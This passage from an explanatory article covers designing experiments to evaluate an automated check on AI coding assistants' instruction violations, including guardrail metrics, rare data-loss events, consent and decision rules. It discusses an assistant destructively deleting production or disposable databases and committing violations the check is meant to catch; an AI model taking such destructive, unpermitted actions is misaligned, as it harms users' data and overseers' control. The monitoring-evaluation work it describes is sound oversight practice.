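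It is better to require that the whole confidence interval stay within the limit. If users attempt five tasks each and complete 70% of them, with the same correlation of 0.1, ruling out a fall of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes about 1,030 users per group, assuming the check has no real effect on completion. Ruling out a fall of 1 point would take about nine times as many, so a strict guardrail can need more users than the primary metric.

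One metric can also improve while another worsens. When the Copilot team prevented ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, dismissals fell by 22.4% but suggestions took 4.3% longer to appear. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures instead of optimizing one. That is sensible for judging general quality, but a check designed to prevent violations still needs a primary metric that can show the check has failed.

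### Rare and severe events

An experiment large enough to measure the overall violation rate can miss destructive actions entirely. If none of n independent users loses data, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the true share of users who would:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

The Copilot team surveyed about 200 active users of its new model, and none of the 25 who replied reported a decline in quality. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 12% on the share of users who would report a decline, and the exact calculation gives 11.3%. Both limits assume that the 25 were typical of active users, but they chose to reply and so may not have been.

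In the invented test, zero data losses among 1,160 treatment users would give an upper limit of about 0.26%. In a product with 100,000 users, up to 260 people could still lose data every two weeks. The limit also assumes that the team notices every loss. If it notices only half, the limit doubles.

Showing that the check makes such losses rarer is even harder. If, without the check, 1 user in 10,000 loses data over two weeks, detecting a 50% drop in that rate would take about 470,000 users per group. Teams have to rely on other evidence, such as controlled tests in which the assistant has many chances to delete a disposable database.

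The control group also raises an ethical problem. If the check runs silently in that group and flags the deletion of a production database, the team's software has detected the danger without preventing it. The team can avoid this by blocking irreversible actions in both groups and testing the check only on other actions. The experiment then can't measure the benefit of blocking irreversible actions, but it was too small to do so anyway.

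### Consent and missing logs

Counting violations requires reading instructions, commands and sometimes source code, which is more intrusive than counting clicks. Users should know that the team may test changes on them, what it records and how to refuse. Employers may also have to agree, since the code often belongs to them. When Anthropic made its automated check the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, it left the check off by default for enterprise customers to give administrators time to review it. A team experimenting on company accounts could similarly ask administrators first, then randomize among the companies that agree.

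A test that users discover by accident can cause confusion. According to heise online's *Anthropic is temporarily removing Claude Code from the Pro tariff*, users noticed that Claude Code had disappeared from the published list of Pro features and discussed it on Reddit. An Anthropic manager explained on X that it was a test on 2% of new sign-ups. That test concerned prices and plans, but an unexplained block in the middle of someone's work could cause at least as much alarm, so each block should come with a short explanation and a way to report a mistake.

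Before assigning users to groups, the team should exclude those who have already refused to share logs. This keeps the groups comparable, although the result may not apply to the excluded users, who may work on more sensitive code. Refusals after assignment are a bigger problem because the check may have caused them. The team must stop collecting data from those users, but it can report how many left each group and calculate how the result would change if the users who left had unusually many violations.

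### Reaching a decision

The team should write the decision rule before seeing any results. For the check on commands, it could require the 95% interval for the difference in violations per user to lie entirely below zero, and every guardrail to stay within its limit. It should also state how large a reduction would justify using the check, since in a big enough test an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

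Suppose the test ends with 1,160 users in each group. People confirm 0.86 violations per user in the control group and 0.70 in the treatment group, a difference of −0.16 (95% interval −0.28 to −0.04). Labelled samples show no sign that the detector missed more violations in one group than in the other. False alarms and interruptions are within their limits, and so is task completion, which is 0.5 points lower (interval −2.5 to +1.5). But tasks take 4% longer (interval 1% to 7%), so the team can't rule out an increase above its 5% limit.

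Under the rule, the check doesn't go to everyone yet. The team could make it faster, or apply it only to commands where a violation would do serious harm, such as pushes to shared branches. Either change creates a new treatment, which needs its own test. Drawing a new random sample of users for each experiment, as the Copilot team did, would keep habits formed under the first version from affecting the second result.
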